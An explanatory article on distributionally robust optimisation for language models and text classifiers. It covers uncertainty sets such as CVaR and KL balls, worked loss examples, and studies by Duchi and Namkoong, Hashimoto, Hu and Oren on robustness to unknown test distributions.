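# Distributionally robust optimisation for language models and text classifiers facing unknown test distributions

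## Training a model for text whose source is not known in advance

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method of training statistical models for use on data whose distribution the developer does not know exactly. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the training examples. In DRO, the developer chooses a set of distributions that future data might follow, called the uncertainty set, then trains the model to minimise its error on the worst of them. The method has roots in operations research, the mathematical study of planning decisions. From 2019, researchers applied it to language models, which predict text, and to text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as toxic and harmless.

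A distribution assigns a probability to every piece of text that might turn up (for a classifier, to every pairing of a text with its correct label). Newswire and hotel reviews have different distributions, and such differences can be large even within one language. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, sampled sentences from a simple model of Shakespeare and a simple model of the Wall Street Journal, and found no overlap between the two samples. They advise training on the genre of the task, such as legal documents for a system that translates legal documents or questions for one that answers questions. Developers can follow this advice if they know the task, but developers of general-purpose models mostly don't.

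### Loss and perplexity

A loss measures how wrong a prediction was. The standard loss for language models is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Classifiers use the same formula, with the correct label in place of the next word.

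Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per word. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a language of three words, red, green and blue, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, the number of equally likely words. A second model gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, so the probability of the whole text is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.041, and the perplexity is 1.89. Lower perplexity is better, so the second model predicts this text better than the first.

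If the test text changes to "blue blue blue blue red", the first model's perplexity stays at 3 and the second's rises to 6.6, though neither model has changed. Perplexity depends on both the model and the text, which is easy to forget when people quote it as a single score for a model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models, and published OpenAI's own figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that those figures come from one fixed dataset of OpenAI's code. They do not measure loss on other text, such as hotel reviews.

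### What an average hides

Write $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose correct output is $y$. A developer would like to minimise the expected loss over the true distribution of the data. Nobody can compute that, so the developer minimises the average over the $n$ training examples instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i)$$

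This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where "risk" means expected loss. With log loss, it is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, the term used in much of the language-modelling literature. According to *RobustDebias* (2026), ERM is still the general training objective for large language models, and it assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. ERM does well when that assumption holds and data are plentiful.

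The average loss weights each kind of text by its share of the training data. If the data is 90% news and 10% reviews, the objective is 0.9 times the news loss plus 0.1 times the review loss. Cutting the review loss by 1 lowers the objective by 0.1, while cutting the news loss by only 0.12 lowers it by 0.108. A model too small to fit both kinds of text perfectly will therefore fit news.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that more data from the same mixture does not fix a model's poor performance on a rarer source. Suppose, in a simplified version of their setting, that the training mixture is 90% news sentences and 10% review sentences, that the model assigns probabilities to whole sentences, and that no sentence appears in both sources. With unlimited data, ERM recovers this mixture exactly. Each review sentence then gets a tenth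 of the probability that a model of reviews alone would give it, so its log loss is higher by log 10, or 2.3. Each news sentence has an extra loss of only 0.1 compared with a model of news alone. A model that put half of its probability on each source would have an extra loss of 0.7 on both. This evenly split model is worse on the training mixture, with an average extra loss of 0.69 against 0.33, but it is better for anyone who only wants to model reviews. The extra loss is incurred once per sentence, so it is smaller per word in long sentences. Limited model capacity is a separate problem, and Oren and colleagues measured a drop in performance on restaurant reviews when newswire dominated the training text.

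Accuracy can also hide failures on a small group. If 2% of online comments mention some minority and a classifier gets every one of them wrong, it can still be right 98% of the time. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of several hundred experiments, cites a similar case in which toxicity classifiers gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because "gay" occurred so often in toxic comments. The link between "gay" and toxicity is a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but does not hold in general.

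### Known and unknown test domains

A domain is a source or kind of text with its own distribution, such as fiction, telephone calls, biomedical papers or social media posts. The field has no sharp definition of the term. A developer's options for handling a new domain depend on whether anyone can identify it in advance.

Developers who know the test domain and can obtain text from it can use domain adaptation, which fits an existing model to that text. This usually produces a separate model for each target domain. When the domain is unknown, they need one model that stays accurate on whatever text it receives. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, call this generalisation without adaptation, in which training uses no test data, even unlabelled.

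In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, to classify text as human-written, machine-generated or mixed. Its accuracy was 93.7% on text from the training domains and 72.7% on an unseen domain. Further training on examples from the unseen domain raised accuracy there to 91.5%, so adaptation recovered nearly all of the loss when such examples were available. When they instead trained the detector on several benchmarks together and tested it on another, it still did far worse than on familiar text. It also labelled human writing from new domains as machine-generated with high confidence.

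The test distribution can be unknown in two ways, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. They treat all data as a mixture of domains whose weights differ between training and test. In domain generalisation, the test domains have zero weight in training, as when a model is applied to a new hospital or product category. In subpopulation shift, every test domain occurs in the training data and only the proportions change. Their text example of subpopulation shift is a set of 448,000 online comments, on which a toxicity classifier has to do well for comments mentioning each of several demographic groups, some of them rare, without being given the group at test time. The boundary between the two problems is fuzzy, because a domain can be so rare in training that it is effectively absent.

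### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shifts can also be classified by which part of the distribution changes. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, writes $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the test distribution, and splits each into factors.

| Shift | From training to test | Example in text |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ becomes $q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | A sentiment classifier for product reviews meets reviews of a newly launched product. The inputs are new; what makes a review positive is the same. |
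| Label shift | $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ becomes $p(x \mid y)\,q(y)$ | Spam rises from a tenth of all mail to half, while individual spam messages read as they always did. |
| Concept shift | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ becomes $p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$ | "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. |
| Subpopulation shift | $\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(x,y)$ becomes $\sum_i \beta_i\,p_i(x,y)$ | A corpus mixes American and British English, mostly American, and the users turn out to be British. |

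The names of these shifts vary between papers. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, the source of the mascara example, uses "label shift" for what the table calls concept shift.

Types of distribution shift can also overlap. Suppose half the reviews in a training set are for software and half are for mascara, and "it doesn't run" is equally common in both. The phrase is negative for software and positive for mascara, so a classifier that sees only the text can only guess between the two labels with even odds. If all the test reviews are for mascara, the correct label is always "positive". This is a subpopulation shift, because the distribution within each product category is unchanged. It is also a concept shift, because the probability that the phrase is positive has risen from one half to one. Adding the product category to the input would fix this, if the category is known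 at test time.

Any training method has to assume some limit on how the test distribution can differ from the training distribution. Michel gives the extreme case of a two-class task in which the test distribution reverses every label probability. A model that does well on one distribution then does badly on the other, whatever the training method.

### The DRO objective and its bound

DRO makes the restriction explicit. The developer chooses an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible test distributions and solves

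$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

For each model, DRO finds the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which the model's expected loss is highest. It then chooses the model for which this worst-case loss is lowest. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the worst-case loss is the expected loss on that distribution, and DRO reduces to ERM.

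The true test distribution $P_{\text{test}}$ appears nowhere in the objective, which is the attraction. There is still a guarantee about it. If $P_{\text{test}}$ belongs to $\mathcal{Q}$, then for any model

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}\left[\ell_\theta(x,y)\right] \;\le\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

The inequality holds because the largest value in a collection is at least as large as every value in it. By reducing the right-hand side, the developer lowers an upper bound on the test loss. In practice, the expectations on the right are estimated from a finite sample, so the bound holds only up to estimation error. If $P_{\text{test}}$ lies outside $\mathcal{Q}$, the inequality doesn't apply, and the test loss may be below the right-hand side or far above it.

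For the objective to be worth minimising, Michel says, the set must cover the test distributions that matter without being so pessimistic that no model does well on all of it. These conditions can conflict, because a huge set covers nearly everything but may put the ceiling on the loss too high to be useful. Some researchers include every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, and others use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction of the data.

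For language, the uncertainty set usually consists of re-weighted mixtures of the training domains. The guarantee then covers subpopulation shift. It extends to unseen domains only if they are also mixtures of the training domains, an assumption that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes as common in work with several training domains.

### News, reviews and medical notes

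Suppose again that the training text is 90% news and 10% reviews, and a developer has to choose between two finished models. Model A has a loss of 1.0 on news and 4.0 on reviews, and Model B has a loss of 1.6 on both. A's perplexity per word is therefore about 2.7 on news and 55 on reviews, while B's is about 5 on both. On the training mixture, A's average loss is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.3 and B's is 1.6, so under ERM the developer picks A.

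In this example, the DRO uncertainty set contains every possible mixture of news and reviews. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so each model's worst mixture consists entirely of the kind of text on which it does worse. The worst-case values are 4.0 for A and 1.6 for B, so the developer picks B.

| Test text | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| News only | 1.0 | 1.6 |
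| 90% news, 10% reviews | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 80% news, 20% reviews | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Half news, half reviews | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Reviews only | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Medical notes | unknown | unknown |

If the users bring only reviews, B has less than half of A's loss, and the developer knew beforehand that B's loss would not exceed 1.6 on any mixture. If the users bring the same mixture as the training text, B's average loss is 0.3 higher than A's, and the users did not need its protection. The two models have the same average loss when reviews make up 20% of the test text. A developer who is confident that the share will stay below 15%, for example, can limit the set of mixtures to that range. A's worst-case loss is then 1.45, and DRO also picks A. The choice between A and B therefore depends on a judgement about future text that the training data cannot supply. DRO requires knowing which training sentences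 are news and which are reviews, and finding the worst case takes extra computation during training.

The training text contains no medical notes, and no mixture of news and reviews can produce them, because re-weighting multiplies the share of each kind of text and a share of zero stays zero. This limit is more serious for text than for images. Wang and colleagues point out that photographs and sketches at least share the same range of pixel values, whereas two bodies of text can differ in their vocabulary. B's ceiling of 1.6 does not apply to the notes. B might have a loss of 7 on them and A a loss of 5, perhaps because clinical prose is closer to news than to reviews, or the losses might be reversed; the table is consistent with both. The developer can find out which model does better only by testing on medical notes, and anyone with enough notes for a test could also put some into the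 training text and add them to the uncertainty set.

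## Worst-case training before it reached language models, to 2018

Around 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions on the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Robust optimisation, a branch of operations research, applies this rule to plans with uncertain inputs such as prices or delivery times. The planner gives a range for each input and looks for the cheapest plan that works for every value in those ranges, without using probabilities. Stochastic programming instead treats the inputs as random with a known distribution and minimises the expected cost.

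DRO combines the expected loss of stochastic programming with the worst case of robust optimisation. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock before knowing demand. Scarf assumed that the newsvendor knows only the mean and variance of demand, and planned for the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Sentences have no mean or variance, so language researchers mostly needed a different kind of uncertainty set, containing the distributions close to observed data.

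Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues worked out how to optimise over such sets in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities* (2013). Suppose the newsvendor has recorded demand on $N$ days as low, medium or high. The recorded frequencies $p$ only estimate the true probabilities, so the uncertainty set contains every distribution $q$ whose divergence from $p$ is at most some radius $\rho$. A divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and a common one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$.

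Ben-Tal and colleagues chose the radius $\rho$ so that the set contains the true probabilities with a given confidence, such as 95%. For the KL divergence, three demand levels and 95% confidence, $\rho$ is about $3/N$, or 0.03 after 100 days and 0.003 after 1,000. In a test with twelve products, the robust orders earned less total profit on average than ordinary ones when $N$ was small and about the same when it was large. When the goal was to maximise the profit on the least profitable product, the robust orders did better on average and avoided large losses.

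This radius shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, because it guards only against a sample that misrepresents a fixed distribution. More training data does not solve the problem a developer faces when users may bring a different kind of text. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) therefore keeps the radius fixed regardless of sample size.

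### Conditional value at risk

CVaR comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used it to choose portfolios with small average losses in their worst outcomes, and noted that the method also works outside finance. As an uncertainty set for text, it contains every distribution $q$ that satisfies

$$\alpha \, q(x) \le p(x) \quad \text{for every sentence } x,$$

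where $p$ is the training distribution and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which $q$ raises or lowers the weight of a training example. CVaR caps it at $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, no sentence can become more than five times as common as it was in training.

If $\alpha q(x)$ never exceeds $p(x)$, subtracting $\alpha q$ from $p$ leaves a remainder that is never negative, so $p$ is a mixture in which $q$ has a share of $\alpha$. The set therefore contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training text, and the developer does not need to name these subpopulations or label their members.

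For example, ten equally likely sentences with losses 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 6 and 9 have a mean loss of 2.8. With $\alpha = 0.2$, each sentence's probability can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5, so the worst distribution puts 0.5 on each of the sentences with losses 6 and 9. The CVaR is $(9 + 6)/2 = 7.5$, the average over the worst fifth of the data. At $\alpha = 1$ the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ falls towards 0 it approaches the largest single loss.

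In training, the losses change at every step, and sorting a large corpus each time would be slow. The dual formula avoids the sorting:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[(\ell(x) - \eta)_+\big] \right\}$$

Here $(z)_+$ means $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so only losses above the cut-off $\eta$ count. At $\eta = 3$ in the example, two sentences have losses above the cut-off, by 3 and by 6. The average excess over all ten sentences is 0.9, so the objective is $3 + 0.9/0.2 = 7.5$. Every cut-off from 3 to 6 gives this minimum, while a cut-off of 2 or 7 gives 8. The formula replaces the inner maximisation over distributions with a minimisation over one number, which the developer can adjust along with the model's parameters.

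CVaR training takes little computation and needs no labels. The developer has to choose $\alpha$, and sentences with losses below the cut-off do not contribute to that step's update. CVaR also treats a sentence in a rare dialect and a garbled one alike, since both have high losses. Later researchers changed what the fraction $\alpha$ applies to. Oren and colleagues used the worst topics instead of the worst sentences, and others from 2020 onwards trained on the few highest losses in each batch.

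### Divergence balls and exponential weights

A KL ball contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the training distribution is at most $\rho$. To find the worst one, imagine moving a little probability from one sentence to another. This may raise the expected loss, and it also uses up some of the permitted divergence. Let $\tau$ be the exchange rate between the two. At the worst distribution no such move can be worthwhile, which requires $\ell(x) - \tau \log\big(q(x)/p(x)\big)$ to be the same for every sentence. Solving for $q$ gives

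$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\ell(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\, e^{\ell(x')/\tau}}$$

Each sentence's weight grows exponentially with its loss. A small radius corresponds to a large $\tau$ and nearly equal weights, while a larger radius lowers $\tau$ and concentrates the weight on the hardest sentences. For the ten sentences, the worst-case probabilities are:

| Loss of the sentence | Training probability | CVaR, α = 0.2 | KL ball, τ = 10 | KL ball, τ = 2 |
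|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (four sentences, each) | 0.100 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.013 |
| 2 (three sentences, each) | 0.100 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.133 | 0.155 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.696 |
| Expected loss | 2.8 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 7.5 |

The two values of $\tau$ correspond to radii of about 0.04 and 1.18. At $\tau = 2$ the expected loss almost equals the CVaR, but 70% of the weight is on a single sentence. CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ would not allow that, because it caps every probability at 0.5. The KL ball has no such cap, so one extreme example can dominate. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the worst-case loss under a KL ball can be infinite if high losses are common enough.

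The chi-square divergence, the average of $\big(q(x)/p(x) - 1\big)^2$ over the training distribution, lies between these two. Its dual formula has a cut-off like CVaR's, but it squares the amount by which each loss exceeds the cut-off, so the worst sentences count for more.

### Wasserstein balls

Unlike CVaR sets and divergence balls, a Wasserstein ball can contain distributions with sentences that never occur in training. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball around a set of photographs includes slightly altered versions of them, and training on the worst of these can protect a classifier against small malicious changes to its input. Text first needs a measure of distance between sentences. This is hard to define because changing one letter can reverse the meaning, as when "the drug is not safe"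 becomes "the drug is now safe", while two paraphrases may share no words. A training program can find the worst case for an image by adjusting pixels continuously, but there are no intermediate sentences between "not" and "now". For text it has to search through substitutions, whose number grows rapidly with sentence length. Duchi and Namkoong note that even for ordinary numerical data, Wasserstein problems have tractable forms only under restrictive conditions.

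### What fixed-radius robustness costs in data

Duchi and Namkoong studied a family of divergences indexed by a number $k$ greater than 1. It includes the chi-square divergence at $k = 2$, approaches KL as $k$ falls to 1, and leads to CVaR as $k$ goes to infinity. For a given radius, a lower $k$ means a larger uncertainty set. They proved that the worst-case loss over each set equals a minimum over a cut-off $\eta$:

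$$\min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + c\; \mathbb{E}_p\big[(\ell(x) - \eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*} \right\}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}$$

where $c$ depends on $k$ and the radius. Protection against a shifted distribution is thus equivalent to good performance on the high-loss tail of the training distribution.

They also proved how quickly a model trained on $n$ examples approaches the best achievable worst-case loss. For $k \ge 2$ the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the usual statistical rate, up to a logarithmic factor. For lower $k$ it shrinks like $n^{-1/k_*}$. At $k = 1.5$ that is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the gap takes eight times as much data instead of four times as much. A matching lower bound shows that no training method can do better in general. The slowdown comes from rare examples with very high loss, which can determine the worst-case loss but be missing from the sample. The upper bounds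 assume that losses have a maximum. Log loss has none, so the theorem covers language models only if the developer limits the loss in some way.

In two simple problems, estimating a mean and fitting a linear regression, CVaR can protect hidden groups. As $\alpha$ falls to 0, the solution approaches the one that minimises the worst group's loss, even though the method never receives the group labels.

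In their most relevant experiment, they trained a linear classifier to recognise digits, using features from a neural network. Up to 10% of the 60,000 training images were typewritten and the rest were handwritten, and neither ERM nor the chi-square method was given labels for which were typewritten. With 10% typewritten digits in training, the error on typewritten test digits was 2.1% for ERM and 0.6% for the chi-square method. With 1.7%, the errors were 5.1% and 3.8%, and on the hard digit 9 they were 9.4% and 4.1%. With none, the errors were 17.4% and 16.8%, and the chi-square method was worse than ERM on the digit 6, as the limit on re-weighting would suggest. On handwritten digits, the chi-square method's error was at most 0.2 percentage points higher than ERM's.

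The method needs no group labels, but the program must compute the worst-case weights over the whole training set at each step, and the developer must choose both $k$ and the radius. Duchi and Namkoong have no general rule for choosing them. They suggest splitting held-out data by label value and picking the settings that do best on the worst part, or tuning on a small sample from a subpopulation known to be difficult.

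### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, considered what happens when a company retrains a model on data from its own users. People for whom the model works badly tend to stop using it, so their group supplies less data and the next model may serve them even worse.

In one of their examples, users belong to two groups, whose data lie at −1 and +1. The model is a single number, and the loss is the squared distance. After each round a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays, and the same number of new users joins each group. With equal groups, ERM chooses 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and 37% of each stay. If the split becomes 51 to 49 by chance, ERM moves to 0.02. The larger group's loss falls to 0.96 and the smaller group's rises to 1.04, so 38% of the larger group stay and 35% of the smaller,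 and the next split is 51.1 to 48.9. The imbalance keeps growing, by about a tenth per round at first, until the model fits almost only the larger group. Hashimoto and colleagues derived a general condition for this instability, which depends on how much lowering one group's loss raises another's and on how readily users leave.

Their remedy is to minimise the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball. They proved that a ball of radius $(1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$ contains every group with a share of at least $\alpha_{\min}$, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on each such group's loss. The developer has to guess the smallest share but does not need to know who is in which group or how many groups exist. The radius is larger than necessary, which keeps the bound valid but loosens it. For a group with a 10% share, the formula gives a radius of 81, but the likelihood ratio is at most 10, so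 the divergence is at most 9. The bound is also loose when a group with a low average loss has a few members with very high losses, because training then concentrates on them. If the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round, no group's share falls below $\alpha_{\min}$, though Hashimoto and colleagues say that this condition is hard to check in practice.

In a simulation with two groups of equal size, logistic regression trained by ERM usually lost accuracy quickly on one group after about 300 rounds. DRO kept accuracy at about 80%.

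Hashimoto and colleagues then tested autocomplete for tweets. The 366,361 tweets came from two estimated demographic groups, one writing mostly African-American English and the other mostly Standard American English. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, with ERM and with DRO on five mixtures of the two dialects, in which the share of African-American English ranged from 10% to 90%. Crowd workers each retyped ten tweets from one dialect on an on-screen keyboard with the model's suggestions, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would use the system for their own writing. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the two user groups would grow or shrink over repeated retraining.

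In the simulation, DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention for Standard American English fell slightly. Under DRO the minority group was more satisfied than the majority, which surprised Hashimoto and colleagues. Workers' comments suggested that people valued help with slang more than help with common words. The evidence for the feedback loop is indirect, since the study did not observe real users leaving or staying, and the workers were not necessarily speakers of the dialect they typed.

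The training needs no demographic labels and only a small change to ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with one setting to tune, the cut-off $\eta$. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, where the group it implicitly protects may differ from groups that have historically suffered discrimination. They also warn about noise, because DRO gives extra weight to the outliers that classical robust statistics discards, and an attacker could add high-loss data that looks like a minority.

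### When worst-case training gives the ordinary classifier

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016, published at a conference in 2018), Hu, Niu and colleagues found a more basic difficulty with classifiers. Developers usually train a classifier on log loss but judge it by its error rate, which counts each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0.

When the loss is the error rate, all mistakes are equally bad, so the worst-case distribution can only move probability from correct examples to incorrect ones. Under CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$, this multiplies every classifier's error by five, up to a limit of 100%. An error rate of 5% becomes 25% and one of 8% becomes 40%, so the ranking stays the same. Hu and colleagues proved more generally that, for any divergence ball of this type, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest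 worst-case error. A developer who picks settings by worst-case error will therefore pick the ones that are best for the training distribution.

Hu and colleagues proved that even with log loss, if the model can represent any function and data are unlimited, a DRO solution exists that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With finite data and a restricted model that outputs a single score, every solution DRO training can reach is also a possible solution of ERM with a steeper loss, which punishes large errors more. The steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, and Hu and colleagues expect little robustness in return.

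These theorems are consistent with the gains that Hashimoto and colleagues and Duchi and Namkoong observed. Both used linear classifiers, which cannot fit every group perfectly, so a steeper loss can change how the model trades off errors between groups. The mismatch also disappears for a language model scored by perplexity, because log loss is both the training loss and the basis of the final score, but the sensitivity to outliers remains.

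Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to an uncertainty set that lets each example's weight change separately. They propose that the user divide the data into groups and assume a subpopulation shift, in which all examples in a group share one weight.

Suppose classifier A has an error rate of 2% on a group with 90% of the data and 40% on a group with the other 10%, while classifier B has an error rate of 7% on both. Their average error rates are 5.8% and 7%. If single examples can become up to five times as common, the worst-case error rates are 29% for A and 35% for B, so A is still better. If only whole groups can change weight, with the same fivefold limit, the smaller group can grow to at most 50% of the data. The worst-case error rates are then 21% for A and 7% for B, so B is better.

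Under a KL ball, the worst-case factor for a group is proportional to $e^{\text{(average loss of the group)}/\tau}$, which is the exponential weighting from above applied to group averages. Calculating it adds almost no computation to a training step. For the chi-square divergence with a small radius $\delta$, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the error across groups. This formula shows the user the trade-off between average error and sensitivity to shifts.

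Hu and colleagues compared ERM, example-level DRO and their group-level version with linear models on eight datasets. One was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts sorted by topic. They merged its topics into seven broad classes and kept the original topics as groups:

| Method | Ordinary error (%) | Worst-case error over group proportions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 19.0 | 35.6 |
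| Example-level DRO | 20.6 | 37.8 |
| Group-level DRO | 23.3 | 31.1 |

Example-level DRO had higher worst-case and ordinary error than ERM. Group-level DRO lowered the worst-case error by 4.5 points but raised the ordinary error by 4.3, so it helps only if the proportions shift towards the harder topics. The test also favoured group-level DRO, because the worst-case error used the same groups and radius as the training.

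The user has to supply the groups. Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, finer subcategories, or the time and place of collection, reasoning that data gathered in the same circumstances are likely to become more or less common together. Such records may already exist for text from known sources. Michel describes collecting demographic labels as expensive and ethically fraught.

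## The first distributionally robust language model, built on topics, 2019

Oren and colleagues trained a language model on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, and its perplexity on new Yelp reviews was 32. When they added 4.5 million newswire sentences to the same training data, making it 90% news, the perplexity rose to 43, meaning the model predicted reviews less well.

A rise in perplexity from 32 to 43 adds 0.30 to the log loss per word. As calculated earlier, the small share of reviews raises an ideal ERM model's log loss by at most 2.3 per review sentence. At 0.30 per word, a sentence reaches that limit after eight words, so if the average review sentence is longer, the small share of reviews doesn't explain the whole rise. Training time may explain some of it. Oren and colleagues trained for 30,000 batches of 500 sentences, settings they had tuned on Yelp alone, and on the mixture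 only about 1.5 million of those 15 million sentences would have been reviews. A model of fixed size also has to use some of its capacity for news.

Oren and colleagues presented their remedy, topic CVaR, at the EMNLP language-processing conference in November 2019. Like the group-level method of Hu and colleagues, it re-weights whole groups of examples, but it finds the groups automatically by clustering sentences into topics. They used Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, whereas Hashimoto and colleagues had used much simpler bigram models for their tweets.

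### Why the worst sentences are the wrong target

Applying CVaR to individual sentences would train the model on the fraction α with the highest losses. Reviews would get more weight because they are rare in the mixture and have high losses, but so would garbled sentences.

Oren and colleagues illustrate this with a world of only six sentences. Two are reviews and share 10% of the training probability. Four are news and share 90%, and one of these four is ungrammatical and extremely rare. To put numbers on it, suppose that each review has a probability of 5%, three news sentences have about 30% each, and the ungrammatical one has 0.1%. Suppose also that the model can represent any distribution over the six. Each training method then leads to different probabilities:

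| Sentence | ERM (same as the training text) | CVaR over sentences, α = 0.006 | CVaR over topics with log loss, α = 0.2 | CVaR over topics with baselined loss, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two reviews | 5% | 16.7% | 20% | 25% |
| Each of the three ordinary news sentences | about 30% | 16.7% | 20% | 16.7% |
| The ungrammatical news sentence | 0.1% | 16.7% | 0.07% | 0.06% |

At α = 0.006, sentence CVaR lets the weight of the ungrammatical sentence grow from 0.1% to a sixth. The model that best protects against every permitted distribution then gives all six sentences the same probability, so it would produce the ungrammatical sentence one time in six. A larger α reduces this problem in this tiny example, but it did not help on real text. With α = 0.2, sentence CVaR had a perplexity above 80 on Yelp for every mixture that Oren and colleagues tried, nearly twice ERM's worst perplexity.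 They explain that the worst fifth of a corpus can consist solely of disfluent sentences that resemble no real test text. Hashimoto and colleagues had warned of this sensitivity to noise a year earlier.

Topic CVaR applies the same cap to topics. If $p_z^{\text{train}}(z)$ is the share of topic $z$ in the training text, the uncertainty set contains every set of topic shares $p_z$ with

$$\alpha\, p_z(z) \le p_z^{\text{train}}(z) \quad \text{for every topic } z.$$

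Within a topic, sentences keep their relative frequencies. The ungrammatical sentence can gain weight only if the whole news topic does, so it stays rare. This protection depends on the clustering, because DRO can still raise the weight of garbled sentences if they share enough vocabulary to form their own topic.

The method assumes that the test text is a new mixture of the training topics, with no topic more than 1/α times as common as in training, and that the sentences on each topic look as they did in training. The second assumption is strong for text. A food topic may contain both restaurant reviews and news stories on farming, and raising the topic's weight raises both.

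### The problem with hard topics

A second difficulty remains after replacing sentences with topics, because some topics are harder to predict than others. The entropy of a topic is the lowest average log loss that any model could reach on it. In the six-sentence world, the news has an entropy of about log 3 because there are about three equally likely news sentences, and the reviews have an entropy of log 2 because there are two equally likely reviews.

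Suppose a model gives topic $z$ a total probability of $w_z$ and matches the true distribution within the topic. If no sentence belongs to two topics, the model's average log loss on the topic is $H_z - \log w_z$, where $H_z$ is the topic's entropy. Worst-case training pushes these losses to be equal, which happens when $w_z$ is proportional to $e^{H_z}$. The news therefore gets 60% of the probability and the reviews get 40%.

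The difference is mild in this example but enormous with real text, because a sentence's log loss is a sum over its words and entropies run to dozens of nats. If an average news sentence has an entropy of 60 and an average review sentence has one of 40, equal losses require the model to favour news by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. The cap does not prevent this, since α = 0.2 allows the share of news to rise from 90% to 100%. In their experiments, Oren and colleagues found that CVaR with log loss made models focus almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories, and so neglect the reviews it was meant to protect.

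### The baselined loss

The solution is to measure each topic's loss against the lowest loss achievable on that topic. Oren and colleagues define the baselined loss of a sentence $x$ from topic $z$ as

$$\ell(x, z; \theta) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p_\theta(x),$$

where $p(x \mid z)$ is the true probability of the sentence within its topic and $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. Averaging over all sentences in the topic gives

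$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid z)}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] - H_z = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,p_\theta\big).$$

The baselined loss of a topic is thus the KL divergence between the topic's true distribution and the model. It is zero for a perfect model of that topic, however hard the topic is. The training objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{p_z} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,p_\theta\big)\Big],$$

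with $p_z$ limited by the cap above.

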